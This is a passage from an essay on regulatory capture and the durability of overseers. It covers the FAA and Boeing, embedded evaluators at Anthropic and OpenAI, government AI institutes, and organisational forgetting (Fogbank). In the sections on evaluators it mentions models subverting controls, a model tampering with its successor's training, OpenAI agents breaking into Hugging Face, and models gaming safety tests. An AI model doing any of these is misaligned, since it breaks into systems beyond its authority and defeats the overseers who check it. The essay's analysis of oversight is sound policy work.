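An overseer undergoes *capture* when it comes to serve those it oversees. This can happen while it keeps its statute, budget and staff. In 1887 the US Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. Five years later, the president of an American railway asked the lawyer Richard Olney whether to seek the commission's abolition. Olney advised against it, writing that such a commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged.

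Marver Bernstein, a political scientist, turned this expectation into a theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He described commissions as passing through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. During gestation, reformers campaign for years and win a vague compromise law. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces the industry's best lawyers just as the public loses interest. In maturity, its staff settle into routine, hear daily from the industry but hardly from anyone else, and start to avoid conflict. In old age, the commission mainly protects the industry, until a scandal starts a new campaign for reform.

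The economist George Stigler thought a regulator could come to serve its industry without first going into decline. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Firms want things only a state can provide, such as barriers against new competitors, and can offer politicians votes and money in return. Suppose a rule costs 50 million households £2 a year each and gives five firms £20 million each. Each firm could spend millions lobbying for the rule and still profit, but no household will spend a day fighting it to save £2.

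Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, when trucks competed with railways. States where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier ones. That supports his view that organised interests shape rules, but it also shows that the best-known industry doesn't always win.

US airline regulation is a harder case for both theories. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had long kept fares high and new airlines out. By Bernstein's account, it should have continued. But in the late 1970s its chairman, Alfred Kahn, began removing these controls against the wishes of most large airlines. Congress then deregulated the industry and closed the board.

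Many claims of regulatory capture rest on little more than a decision that pleased an industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that an accuser should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only under strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation. Under weak capture, industry influence does damage but the regulation is still worth having.

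Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) had already shown why outcomes alone can mislead. It models a drug regulator that worries about approving a dangerous product and learns about companies over time. Established firms can get faster approval than newcomers because the regulator knows them better, even though no one has influenced it improperly.

Better evidence comes from studies that compare overseers with different incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants traditionally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 of these plants. For a random half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that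 a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. But it is strong evidence that how overseers are paid and appointed affects what they report.

Evidence on officials who later work for industry is more mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the US Securities and Exchange Commission to defend clients had generally been tougher in their earlier cases. Some officials seem to win a future job by being lenient, and others by showing their skill.

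### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

An overseer may also come to depend on the people it oversees because it cannot do the work without them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf. It appointed these employees individually until a 2005 rule change allowed it to delegate to a whole company. Boeing then chose the employees, who reported to Boeing managers. About 45 FAA staff came to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

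When certification of the 737 MAX began, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020). The aircraft's new MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing originally meant it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not.

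A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. After a false sensor reading, the flight-control software MCAS had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down. Between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

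The FAA had kept its statutory powers, its budget and its right to any document it wanted. But its engineers could ask about a change only if they knew of it, and Boeing largely controlled what they knew. A congressional investigation also found that, in a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived potential undue pressure.

This looks more like weak capture than strong by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because flying had become much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work, and few people would prefer to have no regulator. There is still evidence of intent, since Boeing lobbied for more delegation and later admitted that employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Congress shares the blame, because it passed a law encouraging further delegation weeks before the first crash.

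Taking the work back would also have been expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do so. Congress instead required the FAA in 2020 to approve individual company engineers and barred managers from interfering with them. After the crashes the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of that work. An overseer of AI that relied on a developer's staff or models to run safety tests would be similarly tempted to leave the testing to them rather than pay to do it itself.

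### Whether independence protects an overseer

Independence from politicians protects an overseer from some attacks. The Ming censors would have been safer if the emperor's favourites could not have jailed them. But Bernstein thought independence also helped industries capture their regulators, because a commission outside the president's control lacked the president's backing and had to make peace with its opponents when the industry attacked it.

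Independence also raises a question of legitimacy. In the 2010 Knesset debate, Yariv Levin, who chaired the committee and co-sponsored the abolition bill, said he could argue with another member as an equal but not with "the Oracle of Delphi". He argued that voters had elected him to pursue an agenda, while the commissioner had a personal agenda and the prestige of a neutral expert. Levin was happy to receive forecasts from the Knesset's research staff, but he rejected an appointed official's judgement of what future generations needed.

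The commissioner's defenders replied that he could only advise, and that nobody else lobbied for the unborn. Shoham offered to give up the power to delay bills and even the title of commissioner. Nitzan Horowitz suggested letting each new Knesset replace the office-holder. These concessions would have made the post easier to tolerate by removing much of its independence. Even people who think Levin was wrong about this office should answer his objection, because an overseer that lasts for centuries will mostly restrain people who had no say in creating it.

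One way for an independent overseer to keep its authority is to build its own public support. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter argues that some American agencies, including the Post Office, won freedom of action in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by building a reputation with many different groups. Politicians could still overrule these agencies, but doing so became politically risky.

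Wales has tried a mild version of this. Its Future Generations Commissioner, in office since 2016, advises dozens of public bodies that have a legal duty to consider long-term effects. The deputy commissioner told Kopča that officials are more honest with an adviser who cannot punish them. In a survey for a parliamentary inquiry, 75 per cent of respondents from public bodies found the commissioner's team helpful. Despite this goodwill, the office lost 5 per cent of its budget and a fifth of its staff in 2024. Israel's former deputy commissioner also described close, friendly work with committees, but her office closed anyway. An overseer that can only advise would also be too weak for the grid office's job, which includes shutting the system down.

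The water boards have both power and an interested public, because the people who pay for them also elect them and live behind the dikes. But that public can lose interest when the protection works. In 2008, when the boards held their own postal elections, only about a quarter of voters took part. Turnout passed 40 per cent in 2015, after the government moved the vote to the same day as provincial elections. The best-organised members of the public can also gain more influence than others, and farmers still have reserved seats on the boards.

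Legislators could copy the more useful parts of these arrangements for the grid office. A small levy on every electricity bill could go straight to the office, and customers could elect some of its board. Each director could stay until a successor took over, and a court could appoint the successor if the government missed the deadline. Voters in the rural district would have good reason to support such an office, because their lights go out every night. They would be much harder to rouse over a flaw in the grid system that had not yet caused a blackout.

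## What today's AI overseers rest on

Unlike the Dutch water boards, no AI overseer yet has its own tax or an elected board. Britain, the United States and the European Union set up bodies to examine advanced AI in 2023 and 2024. Since autumn 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have let outside evaluators work in their offices. Both companies have unusual governing structures meant to stop profit from overriding safety.

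| Overseer | Legal basis | Access to models | Power to stop a model | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | With the company's consent | None | Ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department's decision | With the company's consent | None | The commerce secretary |
| EU AI Office | EU regulation and a Commission decision | Legal right, for models on the EU market | Can restrict or recall them | The Commission, but its powers would remain |
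| METR's team at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Similar to an employee's | None | Anthropic |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements with the company | Within an agreed scope | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trust agreement and company charter | Through the directors it elects | Only through the board | A large majority of shareholders |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charter, and terms agreed with two states | Through its safety committee | Can halt a release | Its directors, if the states do not object |

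### Three government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department and has no statute of its own. Ministers choose its leaders, set its budget (about £66 million a year in 2025), and could close it without a vote in Parliament. It has more than a hundred technical staff, many of whom could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

The institute publishes much of its work, but it has no power under British law to test a model before release unless the developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The institute later tested a pre-release version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

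The American body has already come under a hostile administration. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, after an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the institute's first director left within weeks. In June the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness. It survived by the definition in Lewis's study of American agencies, since it stayed in the same place and kept some of its functions. Its funding has been modest, with Congress providing up to $10 million in 2024. In April 2026 another director, Chris Fall, was about to take over, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

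The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act gives these powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and treats the office as part of it. The Commission could therefore close the office and keep the powers, although it would struggle to use them without specialists.

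The EU office had more than 125 staff in 2025. The Commission appoints them and pays them from the EU budget, but many of the technical specialists have contracts that cannot run for more than six years. The office's powers apply to models on the European market, so it may have little authority over a model that a company uses only internally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the worst risks may arise when AI companies use their own models internally. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model with bad aims could act inside the company months earlier, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo says that final testing could not have caught the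 July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a month-long pilot, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

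Anthropic now gives six METR employees company equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls within those categories.

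The first major result came on 5 November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks and interviewed staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

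Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing from it, though the terms let the company veto the whole document. The difference is probably due to what the evaluators had seen, since this review was based only on a report that Anthropic had written. Evaluators with deeper access can reach better-founded conclusions, but they also learn more trade secrets, so the public may see less of the evidence.

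METR has at least shown that it can disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Outsiders have to take much of that judgement on trust. Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement.

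Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with developers.

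OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

- *Apollo Research* has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring.
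- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- *Goodfire*, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. In return, it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to a safety committee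 of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is working unpaid, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Apollo Research's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

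In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce agrees about the access, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. Both see a company's daily work and can question its staff. But a bank cannot make its examiners leave, because federal law entitles them to inspect its books and makes it a crime to obstruct them. Their agencies can also order a bank to stop a dangerous practice.

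In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Senior bank examiners must by law wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods, but these are contractual.

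METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can tell the public what it thinks, while their reports are normally confidential. It needs that freedom more than they do, since it isn't backed by an agency that can issue orders based on its findings.

Even real bank examiners can miss a lot. In 2012 the main regulator of America's national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, whose London traders lost more than $6 billion that year. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important data and that the examiners hadn't followed up on warnings in the reports they did receive. Six people may be able to cover more of Anthropic, which is much smaller than JPMorgan, but they too will find it hard to ask about things nobody has mentioned to them.

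### Boards that can overrule the company

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its founders designed it to eventually elect a majority. The trust can't order engineers to stop training a model, but the directors it elects could replace the chief executive once they hold a majority. Shareholders hold the final power, because a large enough majority of them can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

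The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the OpenAI company and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California gave that power some outside support by attaching safety conditions when they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. But when the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, so halting a profitable model would reduce its wealth.

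OpenAI's earlier history shows that a formal power may have little effect. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had explained their decision poorly, which may have lost them support. But even with a better explanation, a board that wants to stop a popular and profitable project needs employees and investors to accept its decision.

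### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which governments would agree on common principles for human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

An ordinary G20 agreement would not be legally binding. The group works by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot punish a member that breaks a commitment. The compact would not by itself give the UK institute a right to inspect models, nor would it prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access. Governments would have to pass their own laws for that. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

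Such promises can lead to binding rules, though slowly. In 2010 the G20 endorsed the Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital, and many countries wrote them into law. In 2025 some of the later parts had still not taken effect in Britain. The G20 was also endorsing detailed numbers that bank supervisors had already negotiated, while AI evaluators have no comparable standards for governments to adopt. Political support may fade in the meantime. The United States and Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 but refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in 2025.

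### Which arrangements would last

A *change of government* would threaten the EU's powers least. To repeal them, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and most member states would have to approve it. That is difficult but possible, and legislators have already amended the AI Act to postpone some of its duties. The British and American institutes have each survived a change of governing party, with a new name and more emphasis on security. Neither has its own statute, and having one roughly halved the risk of termination among the American agencies that Lewis studied. Carpenter and Lewis found that this risk peaked when an agency was about five years old. The three government bodies reach that age in 2028 and 2029, when Americans, Europeans and Britons are next due to hold major elections.

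None of these overseers has secure funding. The two national institutes depend on budgets that ministers or legislators can cut. METR relies on donors, which frees it from one kind of pressure but doesn't guarantee its income. The OpenAI Foundation is rich, but its wealth is largely tied to the company it oversees, so it could run short of money when the company is struggling and most tempted to take risks. A compulsory levy on AI developers would be more secure, provided the developers could not withhold it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Governments should treat it as one interested party's advice.

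If a company decided to stop accepting oversight, its embedded evaluators would have no legal way to stay. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will end within months unless the company agrees to continue them. Evaluators could complain publicly, and the embarrassment might protect them while customers and politicians were paying attention. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist such a decision by Anthropic's managers, but not by enough of its shareholders. Only the EU office could still demand information from an unwilling company, and it has had that power for just a few months.

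### The case for staying flexible

Some of this fragility may be worth accepting for now. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may even have learned to do well on the tests without becoming any safer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has complained that evaluators' methods vary too much for people to compare their results.

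If Parliament had written the testing methods of 2023 into law, the UK institute might now have to spend much of its time testing finished models, which Apollo considers too late. Short pilots also let evaluators learn what access they need before anyone fixes the terms. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports within a few months, faster than most legislatures could have acted. National constitutions that were easy to amend also lasted longer.

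This is a good argument for flexible methods, but it does not justify making an overseer's access depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A law could guarantee a body's funding and its rights to inspect and publish, while leaving its staff free to choose the tests. The AI Act already does part of this by letting the Commission decide how to evaluate a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence a company's decisions, and better tests alone would not change that.

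A law could still entrench a weak overseer, so legislators might want to review a recently created one every few years. If they miss a review deadline, the overseer should carry on by default. Israel's commissioner lost his post because the Speaker did not start a search for his successor.

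## How expertise survives retirement and disuse

An overseer can have a secure budget and a legal right to inspect everything, yet employ nobody who understands what it finds. Everyone who joined the grid office in 2027 will have retired by about 2070. They can leave manuals, but a manual records only part of what a skilled person knows.

### What manuals leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his starting point, that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Learners can't use this rule because they have no time to calculate,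 and most good cyclists have never heard of it.

Scientists depend on such skills too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Some copied its layout, which happened to have one short wire, before they knew that a longer wire would stop the laser working.

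Two other sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design also rests on tacit knowledge. Their study, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories and on the history of the first bombs. By April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner had even advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because the job would be too easy. But Los Alamos needed several thousand staff and more than two years to build the bomb.

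The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb. It had excellent physicists, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a sketch, measurements and a detailed description, but the work took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain took longer still, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions, so these comparisons are weaker than they look.

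MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish, and later designers would have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them. They add that these designers would at least know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was, and could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. Supporters of disarmament may welcome this loss, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. An AI overseer that stopped practising would unintentionally lose its skills in the same way.

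### The Fogbank affair

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in several American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the two stages of the warhead, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

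By then the agency no longer knew how to make it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report from Congress's auditor, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Contractors had dismantled the production buildings, leaving only a small pilot plant for making test batches.

The NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute that was easier to make. All three parts went wrong:

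- The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the matter.
- The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the agency moved its money to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004, but the staff did less of it than planned.
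- The agency dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000 because it was confident of making Fogbank again, having made it before. The Navy also preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests. Yet the agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 the final batches of new Fogbank turned out to be faulty. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and factories, but it still missed its September deadline. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. It included $22 million for fixing production and $23 million for developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

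The Los Alamos laboratory published its own account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. TWZ reports that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, which was a problem because modern cleaning removed an impurity that the finished material needed. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered. Once the new team understood this, they worked out how much of it was necessary, added it deliberately and monitored it.

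Better records or a few interviews with retired staff would therefore not have been enough, because nobody had known the crucial fact. The old plant had made Fogbank correctly because of the way it happened to clean an ingredient. Keeping the plant in use, unchanged, would have preserved the ability to make Fogbank even though nobody knew this. However, the new team ended up understanding Fogbank better than the people who first made it, so relearning a skill can leave an organisation more competent than before.

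### Lost knowledge or bad management?

At the time, people disagreed about the cause. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the delay seemed to confirm fears that expertise was draining away as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) that the auditors had found terrible management but no general lack of expertise. The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers that the Center reproduced as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency conceded only that retirements had complicated the work of rebuilding.

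NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* offered a third view, that production had only needed some emphasis. NukeWatch favours eventual disarmament and was arguing against people who cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads, while the NNSA had its reputation to protect.

The auditors' dates suggest that lost knowledge and management both mattered, in different ways. Because the agency had forgotten how to do something once routine, it had to build a plant and set aside two years to relearn it. Management explains most of the missed deadline. GAO notes that the plant opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. NukeWatch's view is too simple, since the Code Blue gave Fogbank plenty of emphasis and the agency still missed the deadline. But the work succeeded the following year, so the loss was not permanent.

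The same audit describes an overseer's loss of expertise. The Air Force had appointed an officer to oversee the NNSA's refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb. Air Force officials told the auditors that he lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job and did not warn them that the agency was departing from the agreed tests. The Air Force objected only when most of the testing was over and full production was about to begin. GAO records that it later gave the post to a nuclear and systems engineer supported by more than thirty specialists. This was expensive, but the officer's formal authority had been of little use without such expertise.

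### How fast an organisation forgets

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories, where they can count how many hours workers need to make each ship or aircraft. They usually treat an organisation's skill as a stock that practice fills and time drains:

K₍ₜ₎ = λK₍ₜ₋₁₎ + q₍ₜ₎

Here K₍ₜ₎ is the stock of skill at the end of month t, and q₍ₜ₎ is the practice gained during that month, typically the number of units built. The retention rate λ is the share of the old stock that survives the month. If λ is 1, no skill is lost, and the stock depends only on how much the organisation has ever produced. If λ is lower, recent practice counts for more than old practice.

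In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated λ, the share of its knowledge that a shipyard keeps from one month to the next, at about 0.75. They used records of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American shipyards built to a standard design in the Second World War. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have only 3 per cent of its knowledge left after a year. Peter Thompson used more archival data on the same ships in 2007 and found much slower forgetting, roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month.

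C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) studied the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labor hours needed for each aircraft fell at first, but rose again when demand dropped in the mid-1970s and production slowed, which is hard to explain without forgetting. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96% of its accumulated production experience from one month to the next.

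| Estimate | Left after 6 months without practice | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 18% | 3% | practically none |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 69–78% | 48–61% | 2–9% |
| Benkard, TriStar | 78% | 61% | 9% |

The five-year figures extrapolate well beyond the evidence, since neither the shipyards nor Lockheed stopped for that long and then restarted. "Forgetting" here also covers anything that makes past practice less useful, including layoffs, broken-up teams and changes to the product. Performance also falls proportionally less than the stock. If each doubling of the stock cuts the hours per unit by a fifth, as is common in manufacturing, a factory that keeps only 9 per cent of its stock needs a little over twice as many hours per unit as before. A factory can survive that, but a crew trying to restart a national grid while hospitals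 run on emergency generators may not have twice as long.

Suppose the grid office holds full-scale exercises in running the grid by hand. Each adds 100 units of skill, and the office forgets at Benkard's rate. With an exercise every year, its skill eventually falls to about 158 units just before each new exercise. With one every five years, when a new version of the AI system arrives, it falls to about 9. The yearly programme costs five times as much but leaves the office with nearly seventeen times as much skill at its lowest point. A budget committee that saw only the number of exercises would probably miss this difference.

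### How many people a skill needs

The formula treats an organisation as a single learner. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead modelled a group of N people who pass a skill from one generation to the next. Every newcomer tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, by a typical amount α, because the skill is hard to learn. But their results vary, with a spread β, and occasionally someone does better through luck or a good idea. The next generation copies that newcomer.

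A larger group has more chances to produce such a person. With the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich chose, the average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from copying the best of N learners. The two balance when N = exp(α/β − 0.577). Above that size, the skill improves over the generations. Below it, the skill decays until people are left with a simpler version that they can copy more accurately. If the typical shortfall (α) is five times the spread (β), a group needs about 83 learners to keep the skill. If it is seven times the spread, the group needs about 620. A skill that is somewhat harder to copy can therefore require a much larger group.

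Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, and their tools were among the simplest Europeans had recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but that both practices faded out over several thousand years. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

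Critics have disputed both the Tasmanian case and the model. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment and way of life, so people may have dropped techniques they no longer needed. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016) that learners in small societies often copy their parents rather than the best practitioner in the population, and that studies of hunter-gatherers often find no link between population and the complexity of tools. European records of Tasmanian life are also patchy, and many date from when colonists were killing and displacing the Tasmanians.

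Other evidence supports a weaker version of the idea. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of two to sixteen people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complex designs. Group size seems to matter under some conditions, but nobody could use Henrich's formula to decide how many people a real office needs.

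The grid office has only sixty people, and perhaps five of them would know how to restart a power station. It could take on more learners by training jointly with similar offices abroad. Good teaching would also help, because it reduces α. Weapons laboratories have managed with small groups, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that by 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers and was losing them quickly.

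### Rebuilding Ise

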